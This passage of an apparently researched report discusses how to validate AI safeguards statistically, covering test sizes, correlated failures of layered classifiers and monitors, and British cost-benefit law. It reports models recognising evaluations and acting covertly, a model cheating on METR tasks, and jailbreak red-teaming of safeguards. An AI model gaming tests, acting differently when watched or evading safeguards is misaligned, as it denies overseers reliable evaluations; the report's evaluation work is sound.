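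Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could repair faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

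They found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would reveal a failure after 16 days on average. They set this case aside because flight controls process at least ten inputs a second.

A classifier is much closer to the exception, because the number of tests is a much smaller obstacle than it is for an aircraft. The service in the earlier example, which receives 100 harmful requests a day, would take 82 years to receive three million. At ten tests a second, the developer could run three million tests in three and a half days.

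Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noticed the same shift in conventional software. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the remaining doubt was increasingly about whether the test set-up and scoring could be trusted. They were revisiting their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which had argued that no available evidence could establish the reliability required of some critical software. Besides testing, they had examined trends in repairs, backup systems and good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but those claims often still fell short of the required reliability by several orders of magnitude.

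Littlewood and Strigini argue that the reliability testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. They reject the fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that other writers have attributed to them.

### How other industries responded

Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: accept a lower standard of reliability, or stop trying to measure it by experiment. Civil aviation largely chose the second. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the industry's software standard, DO-178C, sets levels of rigour for development but warns that reaching a level does not establish a failure rate for the software. Littlewood and Strigini had criticised an earlier version of the standard for requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove it had been achieved,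 accepting other evidence that was insufficient.

An annex to IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, applies the 3/*n* rule to software that already has a history of use. A claim of one failure in 1,000 uses needs 3,000 uses without failure, and a claim of one in 100,000 needs 300,000. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the first figure rises to 4,600.

Reliability requirements in the nuclear industry have become stricter without matching progress in proving that systems meet them. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, was required to have at most a one in ten million chance of failing each time it had to act. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the requirement for a reactor proposed 20 years later was one in a billion.

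These regimes may still work. Strigini (2025) describes scheduled air travel as remarkably safe. That safety record is good evidence for aviation's regime as a whole, but it doesn't show which parts an AI developer should copy. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody has collected much hard evidence on which development practices reduce failures.

Daniels and Tudor think it is a mistake to give software a failure rate, because a program doesn't wear out like a metal part and has the same faults on its last day as on its first. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th use, so the program passes 65,535 tests in a row and is then certain to fail. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people are still uncertain about whether and when a program will fail, and that probability is the natural way to express this uncertainty.

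Daniels and Tudor's objection applies less to language models, because they usually generate text partly at random. The same request can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next, so a model has a real failure rate for each request. The objection applies more to a classifier that always gives the same text the same score, because its failure rate depends on the mix of requests it receives.

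### Models that recognise a test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

Testing an AI model can change how it behaves. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported training models not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Experiments that altered the reasoning showed that this awareness made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

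In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce reported that models adapt to who they think is asking, which makes this harder to check. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. With employees of AI companies, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

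The formula for an imperfect grader shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 300 of 3,000 tests provide information about its behaviour in real use, and a clean result supports a claim of at most one failure in 100. If the model recognises every test, the result supports no claim about real use. The developer needs to know what share of tests the model recognises, but can no longer rely on the model's reasoning to reveal it.

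A statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes such behaviour as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further, writing in a passage quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

Selsam's warning applies less to separate classifiers, and evaluations still have some value even for models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. He also said that results are very hard to extend beyond the settings evaluators tested.

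### A system that doesn't stay the same

A reliability claim covers only the version the developer tested, under the conditions of the test. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change to the software, unless the developer can explain why the old results still apply. Repeating the $7.5 million set of expert-written tests for each of four releases a year would cost a developer $30 million a year. The developer will be tempted to rerun a small sample of the tests and assume that the other results haven't changed.

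The way people use a model can also change what it is able to do. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's AI testing body, found that agents' measured abilities changed when it raised the cap on the computing power they could use. A safeguard that works against an agent running for an hour may therefore fail against the same agent running for a week.

Statistically, a million copies of a program running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor object that the million short runs don't even give confidence that the program will last two hours. Likewise, a million chats of a few minutes each without a failure give little information about an agent that works for days and keeps notes from one day to the next.

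### Three answers from one set of tests

So far, every test has had a clear result. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good example of what happens when the results are ambiguous. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on the tasks. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated before, according to R&D World. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts, as METR (2026) reports:

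| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

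If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, it would have to pay for them under the second and third estimates but not the first. Repeating the same tests would narrow the intervals but would not show which scoring rule was right. To find that out, METR would need to test whether Sol can do the tasks when it cannot cheat.

Safeguard tests have the same problem with answers that help an attacker a little. Suppose a model fully answers none of 3,000 harmful requests but gives vague hints for 30 of them. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% if hints don't count as failures and about 1.4% if they do, and the developer usually decides whether they count.

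### Attackers choose their requests

The 3/*n* rule describes the chance of failure on a randomly drawn request, but attackers choose their requests. If one harmful request in 100 million gets past a classifier, three million random tests have only a 3% chance of including such a request. An attacker who learns from each refusal may find one in an afternoon, then reuse it or share it.

Expert time is often a more useful measure than the share of attacks blocked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to defeat for certain kinds of malicious request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours. Every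 system the institute tested was still vulnerable, and the level of protection varied between companies.

A more recent figure is similar. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The two results come from different tests, so they can't be compared closely, but they give no sign of a second 40-fold improvement.

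At $150 an hour, ten minutes of expert time costs $25 and six hours costs $900. The increase probably deters people who are merely curious, and less skilled attackers would need longer than the institute's experts. But $900 is a small expense for a criminal group that expects to make thousands of dollars, and anyone who gets a working attack from someone else needs almost no time.

A successful attack by testers shows how quickly one skilled team got through, and another team might be faster. A failed attempt can give a rough lower bound on the average time a success takes. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour and fail for 100 hours, the 3/*n* rule puts their success rate below three per 100 hours, or an average of at least 33 hours per success. But the chance per hour isn't constant, because testers learn as they go and run out of ideas. The bound also applies only to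 people with similar skills and tools.

### What a trial with 153 people left open

When an attacker gets past a safeguard, the harm depends on how much the model's answers help. The most direct way to measure this uplift is to give some people access to AI, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

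Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with the AI to the rate without it is 0.2 to 2.8, so the AI could have cut the success rate by about four-fifths or nearly tripled it.

Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling the separate tasks, which many more people completed. In this estimate, AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial does not establish whether the models of mid-2025 helped at all. It is fairly good evidence that they did not triple the chance of success on these tasks, but newer models may help more.

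A trial would need about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, and about 3,300 to have the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase. By the time anyone had recruited and trained that many novices, the models in the trial would probably be out of date.

This uncertainty makes the value of a safeguard uncertain too. Suppose a safeguard blocks all of the AI's help, and its value is proportional to the number of extra successes that help would have caused. If novices succeed 1.4 times as often with AI as without it, the AI adds 40% to their successes. At 2.62 times, it adds 162%, so the safeguard is worth about four times as much. At 0.74 times, the AI hinders them, and blocking it prevents no harm.

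### Getting more out of the evidence

Developers can learn about rare failures by recording how close each test came to failing, rather than only whether it failed. When a model refuses a request, they can estimate the chance that it would answer, either by asking many times or by calculating from the model's word probabilities. They then extrapolate from the small group of requests with the highest chances to requests that are rarer still.

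Suppose that among 10,000 test requests, about one in 1,000 has more than a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 10,000 has more than a 0.1% chance. If the pattern continues, one request in 100,000 has more than a 1% chance, and one in a million has more than a 10% chance. If it held over the whole range of probabilities, the average failure rate would be about 1.7 in a million. Supporting that figure with simple pass-or-fail tests would take well over a million requests.

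The method's weakness is its extrapolation, since nearly half of the estimated failures in this example come from requests more dangerous than any the developer would expect to find in its sample. Butler and Finelli warned that a model which predicts moderate failure rates well may not predict very low ones well. The method also can't account for a kind of attack that the test requests don't represent.

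A bug bounty deals with that problem by paying outsiders for new ways past a safeguard. How much an unclaimed bounty shows about the safeguard depends on the size of the prize. Experts who value their time at $150 an hour and think they have a 10% chance of winning $25,000 should be willing to spend about 17 hours trying. If that prize goes unclaimed, it is weak evidence that the safeguard would stop an attacker who spent months on it. A prize may also go unclaimed because people who find a weakness keep it to themselves or sell it elsewhere.

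A good test result may no longer apply once the developer changes the safeguard. For example, Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but those attacks did not test the version the company built for practical use.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced, because random samples don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Sampling from deployment can reveal that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests, but for the most severe harms the first example may already be a disaster.

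Random sampling is also poor at finding rare failures. In the earlier example, a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful requests a day and misses the other ten among 100 million requests. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests a day, they would find a harmful one about once every three years. A company that reports no known failures should therefore also report how it looked for them.

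Finally, a developer can set out a structured safety argument, often known as a safety case. It states a claim about the system, the evidence for the claim and the assumptions that connect them. Littlewood and Strigini would also have it state how much confidence the assumptions deserve. The arithmetic can be sobering. Suppose clean tests support a failure rate of 0.1% if the tests resemble real use, and the developer is 90% confident that they do. If they don't, it expects a failure rate of 20%. Its overall estimate is

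(90% × 0.1%) + (10% × 20%) = 2.09%

Running ten times as many tests would lower this figure only to 2.01%. Raising confidence in the assumption from 90% to 95% would nearly halve it, to about 1.1%. This developer should therefore next spend money on finding out whether the model recognises the tests.

The 90% and the 20% are judgements, and a developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in making them favourable. Writing them down at least lets an outside reviewer dispute them. Strigini observes that spelling out such an argument usually makes the final claim more modest. The claim that a classifier "blocks 99.9% of attacks" might become "blocked 99.9% of the attacks we tried in March, and took two experts six hours to defeat".

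## Do layered safeguards fail independently?

Most developers use more than one safeguard. A chatbot may have refusal training, a classifier that checks requests, another that checks answers and a monitor that alerts staff, so that one can catch what another misses. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, multiplying the miss rates gives 1%, and adding a third with the same miss rate lowers this to 0.1%.

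The miss rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards miss independently, meaning that a miss by the first makes a miss by the second no more likely. If they are independent, multiplying the rates could let two safeguards that each pass 300 tests support a claim of one miss in 10,000, which would take 30,000 clean tests to support directly.

### The formula for two safeguards

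Suppose two safeguards read the same requests, and miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the harmful ones. The share that gets past both is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation of their misses. To see why, score each safeguard 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The joint miss rate is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is *ρ* times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

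If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, both will miss the same request 1% of the time if their failures are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 5.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the second safeguard catches 90% of all harmful requests but only 45% of those the first one missed.

| Each safeguard misses | Joint miss rate if *ρ* = 0 | If *ρ* = 0.1 | If *ρ* = 0.5 |
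|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

A weak correlation between failures matters much more for good safeguards than for poor ones. Compared with independent failures, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of two safeguards that each miss 10%, but multiplies it by about 100 if each misses 0.1%.

A low correlation isn't always reassuring, either. If one safeguard misses 1% of harmful requests and the other misses 10%, the correlation between their misses can't exceed about 0.3. At that value, the weaker safeguard misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing.

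Two safeguards can have correlated misses without sharing any flaw, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose both catch all of 800 plainly worded requests, and each misses a random half of 200 subtle ones. Each misses 10% of the 1,000 requests, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same request 1% of the time. Instead, both miss about 50 requests, or 5%.

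### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced the same question decades ago. Spare hardware works well because parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this benefit doesn't automatically carry over to software, which fails because of design mistakes. N-version programming was an attempt to get a similar benefit for software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

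In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether versions of a program written from the same specification fail independently. They used 27 versions, each of which went through a million automated tests, according to a blog post by Jack Ganssle. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programmers worked at two universities and that the individual versions were extremely reliable. Even so, two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though they limited this conclusion to the program they had studied.

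Defenders of the method replied that several versions can still be more reliable than one. The formula supports this, since a second safeguard that cuts misses from 10% to 5.5% is still useful. Les Hatton argued that a developer who can afford several versions should build them. His critics objected that he had assumed the advantage of several versions keeps growing as each version improves, and that published data cast doubt on this. Under the formula, if the correlation stays at 0.5, a second safeguard only roughly halves the misses, however good both safeguards are.

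Cost was the other obstacle, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes them all, the versions may well contain the same mistakes.

### What a monitor adds to refusal training

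The first two layers of many systems are the model's own refusals and a monitor that reads requests. In Karne's test, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered about 22% of the 1,941 harmful requests (647 in blunt, direct and indirect wordings) at least once in eight tries. Karne's results for four monitors that read only text make it possible to compare multiplication with what actually happened:

| Monitor | Share it misses | Share past model and monitor if independent | Actual share past both | Correlation |
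|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38% | 8% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard | 24% | 5% | 14% | 0.51 |
| WildGuard | 20% | 4% | 10% | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 30% | 7% | 10% | 0.20 |

WildGuard misses far fewer requests than gpt-oss-safeguard, but they add about the same protection, since each stops roughly half of the requests that the model would have answered. Llama Guard 3 stops only about a tenth of them, because it mostly catches blunt requests that the model refuses anyway. The exact figures depend on Karne's equal mix of the three wordings, which real users won't match.

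Karne tested whether indirect requests are mild enough that the model is right to answer them. The test used the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer wording. For 297 of them, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request.

The overlap probably occurs because the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this by shifting Qwen3Guard's internal activity towards the pattern that blunt wording produces, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the model answers, up from 26%.

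Adding a second monitor barely helped when the pair and the single monitor flagged the same share of ordinary chats. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests while flagging 1.8% of ordinary chats. The best single monitor missed 153 when it flagged 1%, but only 116 when Karne loosened it to 1.8%. When Karne held each pair to 1% and counted a flag from either monitor, no pair beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better for only one of the 21 pairs.

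Retraining one monitor did much more. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, it caught 89% of new indirect requests that the model answers, up from 24%. The retraining also raised the rate of false alarms on harmless questions containing violent words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, from 0.4% to 9.4%. A further change to the training lowered that rate to 4.8%. A developer with two overlapping monitors may therefore do better to retrain one than to add a third.

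Karne found similar overlap with a second model, Qwen3-32B. All the requests were single messages in English, and language models wrote the rewordings.

### Written rules and language models

Safeguards that work in different ways may overlap less. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared two kinds of check on actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The first was a set of 174 written rules that look for patterns in the text. The second was what Yang calls a judge, a language model that reads the action and decides whether to allow it. Yang ran the rules and four judges on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

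| Pair | Miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The correlation between these two judges works out at about 0.43. Yang also converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

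The two judges together count as about 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge count as about 2.1. Judges from different companies overlapped nearly as much as judges from the same company, so using a second company does not reliably provide independence.

Yang then compared adding the rules to a group of three judges with adding the fourth judge. Across the four possible groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught only 22. The same action can count once for each group. Yang also added rules for cloud computing, which reduced the number of actions the rule set missed by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

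The figures of 86 and 22 count an action as missed if a judge only refers it to a human. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if somebody reads the referrals and stops the actions, and 9.8% if nobody does.

The good result for rules has serious caveats. Developers had tuned the rules on one of Yang's three collections of actions and patched them after seeing failures in another. On the third, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. On a collection from a different team, pairs of rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang, who also developed the rule system, says the data do not establish independence. The study also did not include an attacker who adapts, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

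### Attacking the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an adaptive attacker in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and ran automated attacks to try to make it answer 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers. The others included two probes of the model's internal activity, two filters on the wording and an instruction that reminds the model to refuse.

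Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and checked whether the attacks succeeded on the same requests. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard at all had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. Most of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. The safeguards do not fail independently, but the experiment can't show that any two share a flaw.

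They then gave all seven safeguards the same attack messages. With four of them, the user received the unprotected model's answer to at least 770 of 800 messages. These four failed together because they barely did anything, but without the comparison to an unprotected model, they would have seemed to fail together because they were similar.

Finally, they attacked the six safeguards together, without the guard model, and 57% of attacks succeeded. The predicted rate was 47%, the share of requests that had got past every one of the six when each was tested separately. The best of the six allowed 65% by itself, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points instead of the expected 17. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted 14%, which is unrealistic because it counts the model's own refusals six times.

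The combined safeguards refused many more harmless requests than their separate results suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the seven-layer system 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 of them between them, but the assembled system refused 83. The extra 23 refusals occurred because some safeguards change the text that the model or a later safeguard receives.

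The guard model accounted for nearly all of the protection:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The difference between 3% and 2% is too small to distinguish from chance, so the six extra safeguards added no measurable protection against this attack, while the refusal rate more than tripled.

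The guard model may not be enough on its own. A second kind of attack got past it 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts per request as the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not report how the full system performed against that attack, so the other six safeguards might have helped.

### Crediting a safeguard with what the others miss

The baseline for a new safeguard is the system with its existing safeguards, so the new one's incremental benefit is only the harm it prevents that the others would let through.

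In the running example, the first safeguard prevents 40% of a $20 million expected loss and leaves $12 million a year. Suppose the developer considers a second safeguard that would also prevent 40% if used alone and costs $3 million a year. If losses fall in line with the share of harm stopped, the result depends on the overlap:

| How the appraiser treats the second safeguard | Loss it prevents per year | Net benefit per year |
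|---|---|---|
| As if it were the only one | $8 million | $5 million |
| Independent of the first | $4.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $2.4 million | −$0.6 million |
| Complete overlap | nothing | −$3 million |

The second safeguard breaks even at a correlation of 0.375, which means it stops a quarter of the harm that gets past the first. This fraction is more useful than the correlation because the developer can test it directly, by sending both safeguards the same requests and looking only at those the first one misses. The test needs a large starting set, because if the first safeguard misses 10% of 1,000 requests, only 100 remain for judging the second.

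That test does not replace attacking the assembled system, because safeguards can interfere with each other and an attacker will adapt to the whole system. The developer should run the system with and without the new safeguard, and count successful attacks and false refusals each time.

The incremental benefits of individual safeguards don't add up to the value of the whole system. If two classifiers catch exactly the same requests, removing either one changes nothing, so each has an incremental benefit of zero, but removing both could be disastrous. A developer that wants to save money should therefore compare complete configurations and measure again after each removal.

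### From small open models to commercial systems

The percentages from Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment should not be used to appraise a current commercial system. Vicuna-7B is old, small and easy to attack, and most of the safeguards around it were weak. The results differed even on another small model from 2023, Llama-2-7b-chat, where none of 300 attacks got past all seven safeguards. But that system also refused every harmless request, half of which the model refused even without the safeguards. The experiment covered only single-message attacks, whereas commercial developers can also look for patterns across a conversation or an account.

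Yang's judges included commercial models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which makes them closer to current practice. The overlap between judges is therefore likely to matter for companies that use one language model to check another. Karne's test model is also recent, but Karne used monitors that anyone can download. A company's private monitors, trained on its own traffic, could overlap more or less than these.

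There is some evidence that a well-chosen combination of safeguards works in a commercial setting. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests at Anthropic, a system that combined a probe with a classifier had fewer serious vulnerabilities than a small classifier followed by a larger one. Because the probe reads the guarded model's internal activity, it may catch requests that the text-based classifier misses. However, the comparison doesn't measure whether the probe and the classifier tend to miss the same requests, and the two systems compared also differed in other ways.

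Correlation is also harder to measure when safeguards rarely miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed could learn little about pairs that included the guard model, because it missed too few attacks. If a commercial developer's two safeguards each miss one harmful request in 1,000 and fail independently, the developer would have to send about a million independent harmful requests to expect one joint miss. With a correlation of 0.1, the same million requests would produce about 100 joint misses.

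## How do these corrections change a decision?

Correcting for cost overruns and for overlap between safeguards can turn a measure that looks clearly worthwhile into one that loses money. The appraisal below uses invented inputs to show this. It leaves out discounting, which at 3% a year would lower three years of benefits and running costs by about 6%.

### A monitor that stops paying for itself

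A developer has a safeguard that misses 10% of harmful requests. The requests it misses cause $20 million of harm a year across everyone affected, or $60 million over three years. The developer is considering adding a monitor that would cost $10 million to build and $5 million a year to run, or $25 million over three years. The monitor also misses 10% of harmful requests in testing, so the developer assumes it would stop 90% of the remaining harm. That gives a benefit of $54 million and a net gain of $29 million.

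The first correction triples the build cost by adding 200%, the Treasury's upper figure for software. The second assumes that the two safeguards' misses have a correlation of 0.5, so the monitor catches only 45% of what gets past the first safeguard.

| Corrections | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Yearly harm at which the monitor breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $54 million | +$29 million | $9.3 million |
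| Build cost only | $45 million | $54 million | +$9 million | $16.7 million |
| Overlap only | $25 million | $27 million | +$2 million | $18.5 million |
| Both | $45 million | $27 million | −$18 million | $33.3 million |

The monitor is still worth building if only one of the corrections is made. With both, it is worth building only if the harm is at least two-thirds greater than the developer thinks.

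The 200% overrun is the less reliable of the two corrections because it comes from a handful of old projects. Private IT projects overran by 40% on average in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data. With a 40% overrun, the monitor gains $25 million if the misses are independent and loses $2 million if their correlation is 0.5. At either percentage, the developer should build the monitor in the first case and drop it in the second. The choice of percentage changes the decision only if the correlation is between about 0.17 and 0.46.

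The $18 million loss is also a pessimistic figure rather than a best estimate. If the developer thinks overruns of 40% and 200% are equally likely, and so are correlations of 0 and 0.5, the average result is a gain of $3.5 million. A developer that used the worst value of each input to be careful would turn down a monitor that is worth building on average. Such caution protects taxpayers when the project is a road, but rejecting a safeguard leaves people exposed to harm.

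### Which input to study first

The developer can improve on $3.5 million by finding out more before it decides. If it learned that the correlation was 0.5, it would drop the monitor and avoid an average loss of $10 million. There is a one-in-two chance of this, so the information is worth $5 million. The same calculation works for the other inputs:

| Input | Two equally likely values | Value of knowing it in advance |
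|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm | $10 million or $30 million | $8.4 million |
| Correlation of misses | 0 or 0.5 | $5 million |
| Overrun on the build | 40% or 200% | $2.3 million |

The yearly harm would be the most valuable thing to know, but the developer can measure it only if it comes from frequent losses, such as small frauds, rather than from a rare disaster.

The overlap is much easier to measure, by testing the monitor on requests that the first safeguard misses. A test that starts with 1,000 harmful requests, at $25 of expert time each, costs $25,000, and the answer is worth 200 times that. The developer would need a working prototype of the monitor or a similar product to borrow, and the answer holds only for attacks like those in the test.

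Unless the harm happens often enough to be counted, the developer should study the overlap first. Once the developer knows whether the correlation is 0 or 0.5, a better forecast of the build cost would not help with this decision, because no overrun between 40% and 200% would change it. The forecast would still help with the budget.

### When the cost must be "grossly disproportionate"

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects the fully corrected monitor, because $45 million of cost buys $27 million of benefit. British safety law uses a test that leans the other way. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes employers protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual reading of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020),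 a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the court's view that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, explains that under the case an employer may refuse a practicable measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the employer divides the cost by the benefit and may refuse the measure if the result is higher than a "disproportion factor".

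The usual factors come from HSE's evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. If they applied to the corrected monitor, whose cost is about 1.7 times its benefit, the developer would have to build it even at the lowest of them:

| Who is at risk | Factor | Yearly harm above which the developer must build the corrected monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, low risk | about 2 | $16.7 million |
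| Workers | up to 3 | $11.1 million |
| Members of the public, high risk | about 10 | $3.3 million |

These factors are rules of thumb. HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it.

Even a factor of 10 doesn't make every precaution compulsory. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At HSE's 2003 values for deaths and injuries, eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283, so at a factor of 10 the owner might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. This limit depends on the estimated probability of the accident, which for most AI disasters is a guess.

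### What counts as a cost under this test

The test counts benefits more broadly than costs. HSE wants employers to include every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, but it accepts only the employer's own costs. For an AI monitor, the developer would count the business it lost through false refusals, but not its users' losses. If those users lost $30 million over three years, the full cost to society would be $75 million, or 2.8 times the benefit. The ratio used in the test would stay at 1.7, so a factor of 2 would still oblige the developer to build the monitor.

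*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, adds that whether a company can afford a measure is irrelevant. Under this rule, a start-up would have to meet the same standard as the largest AI company.

HSE also distinguishes lost production from delayed production. Oil left in the ground during repairs can still be extracted later, so the operator may count little more than the interest on the delayed income. An AI developer has a stronger case for counting the whole loss from a delayed release, because rivals' models will probably make its model obsolete by the same date whether or not the release is delayed.

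Optimism adjustments can work against safety. A developer that doesn't want to build a monitor benefits from a high cost estimate, so it has a reason to add the full 200%. HSE's inspectors look for excessive costs and would presumably ask the developer to defend that figure. They also expect a margin for uncertainty. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the ratio of cost to benefit has to be more than three times the disproportion factor to persuade HSE, unless the developer has already used the most cautious values. With a disproportion factor of 2, the cost would have to be more than six times the benefit. If the monitor cost $45 million, the developer would have to show that it prevents less than $7.5 million of harm.

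Sometimes the company can't use the arithmetic to decide. Regulators expect employers to follow "relevant good practice", meaning controls that normally reduce a similar risk far enough. HSE doesn't let employers use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective. If agent monitors became standard among AI developers, a regulator could apply the same rule to a company that refused to use one. ONR concedes that the concept of good practice is less helpful for novel risks. The concept also has no basis in legislation, so a court could disagree with the regulator.

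The 1974 Act also deals with health and safety, so the test would not protect people whose only loss was stolen money.

### The case against gross disproportion

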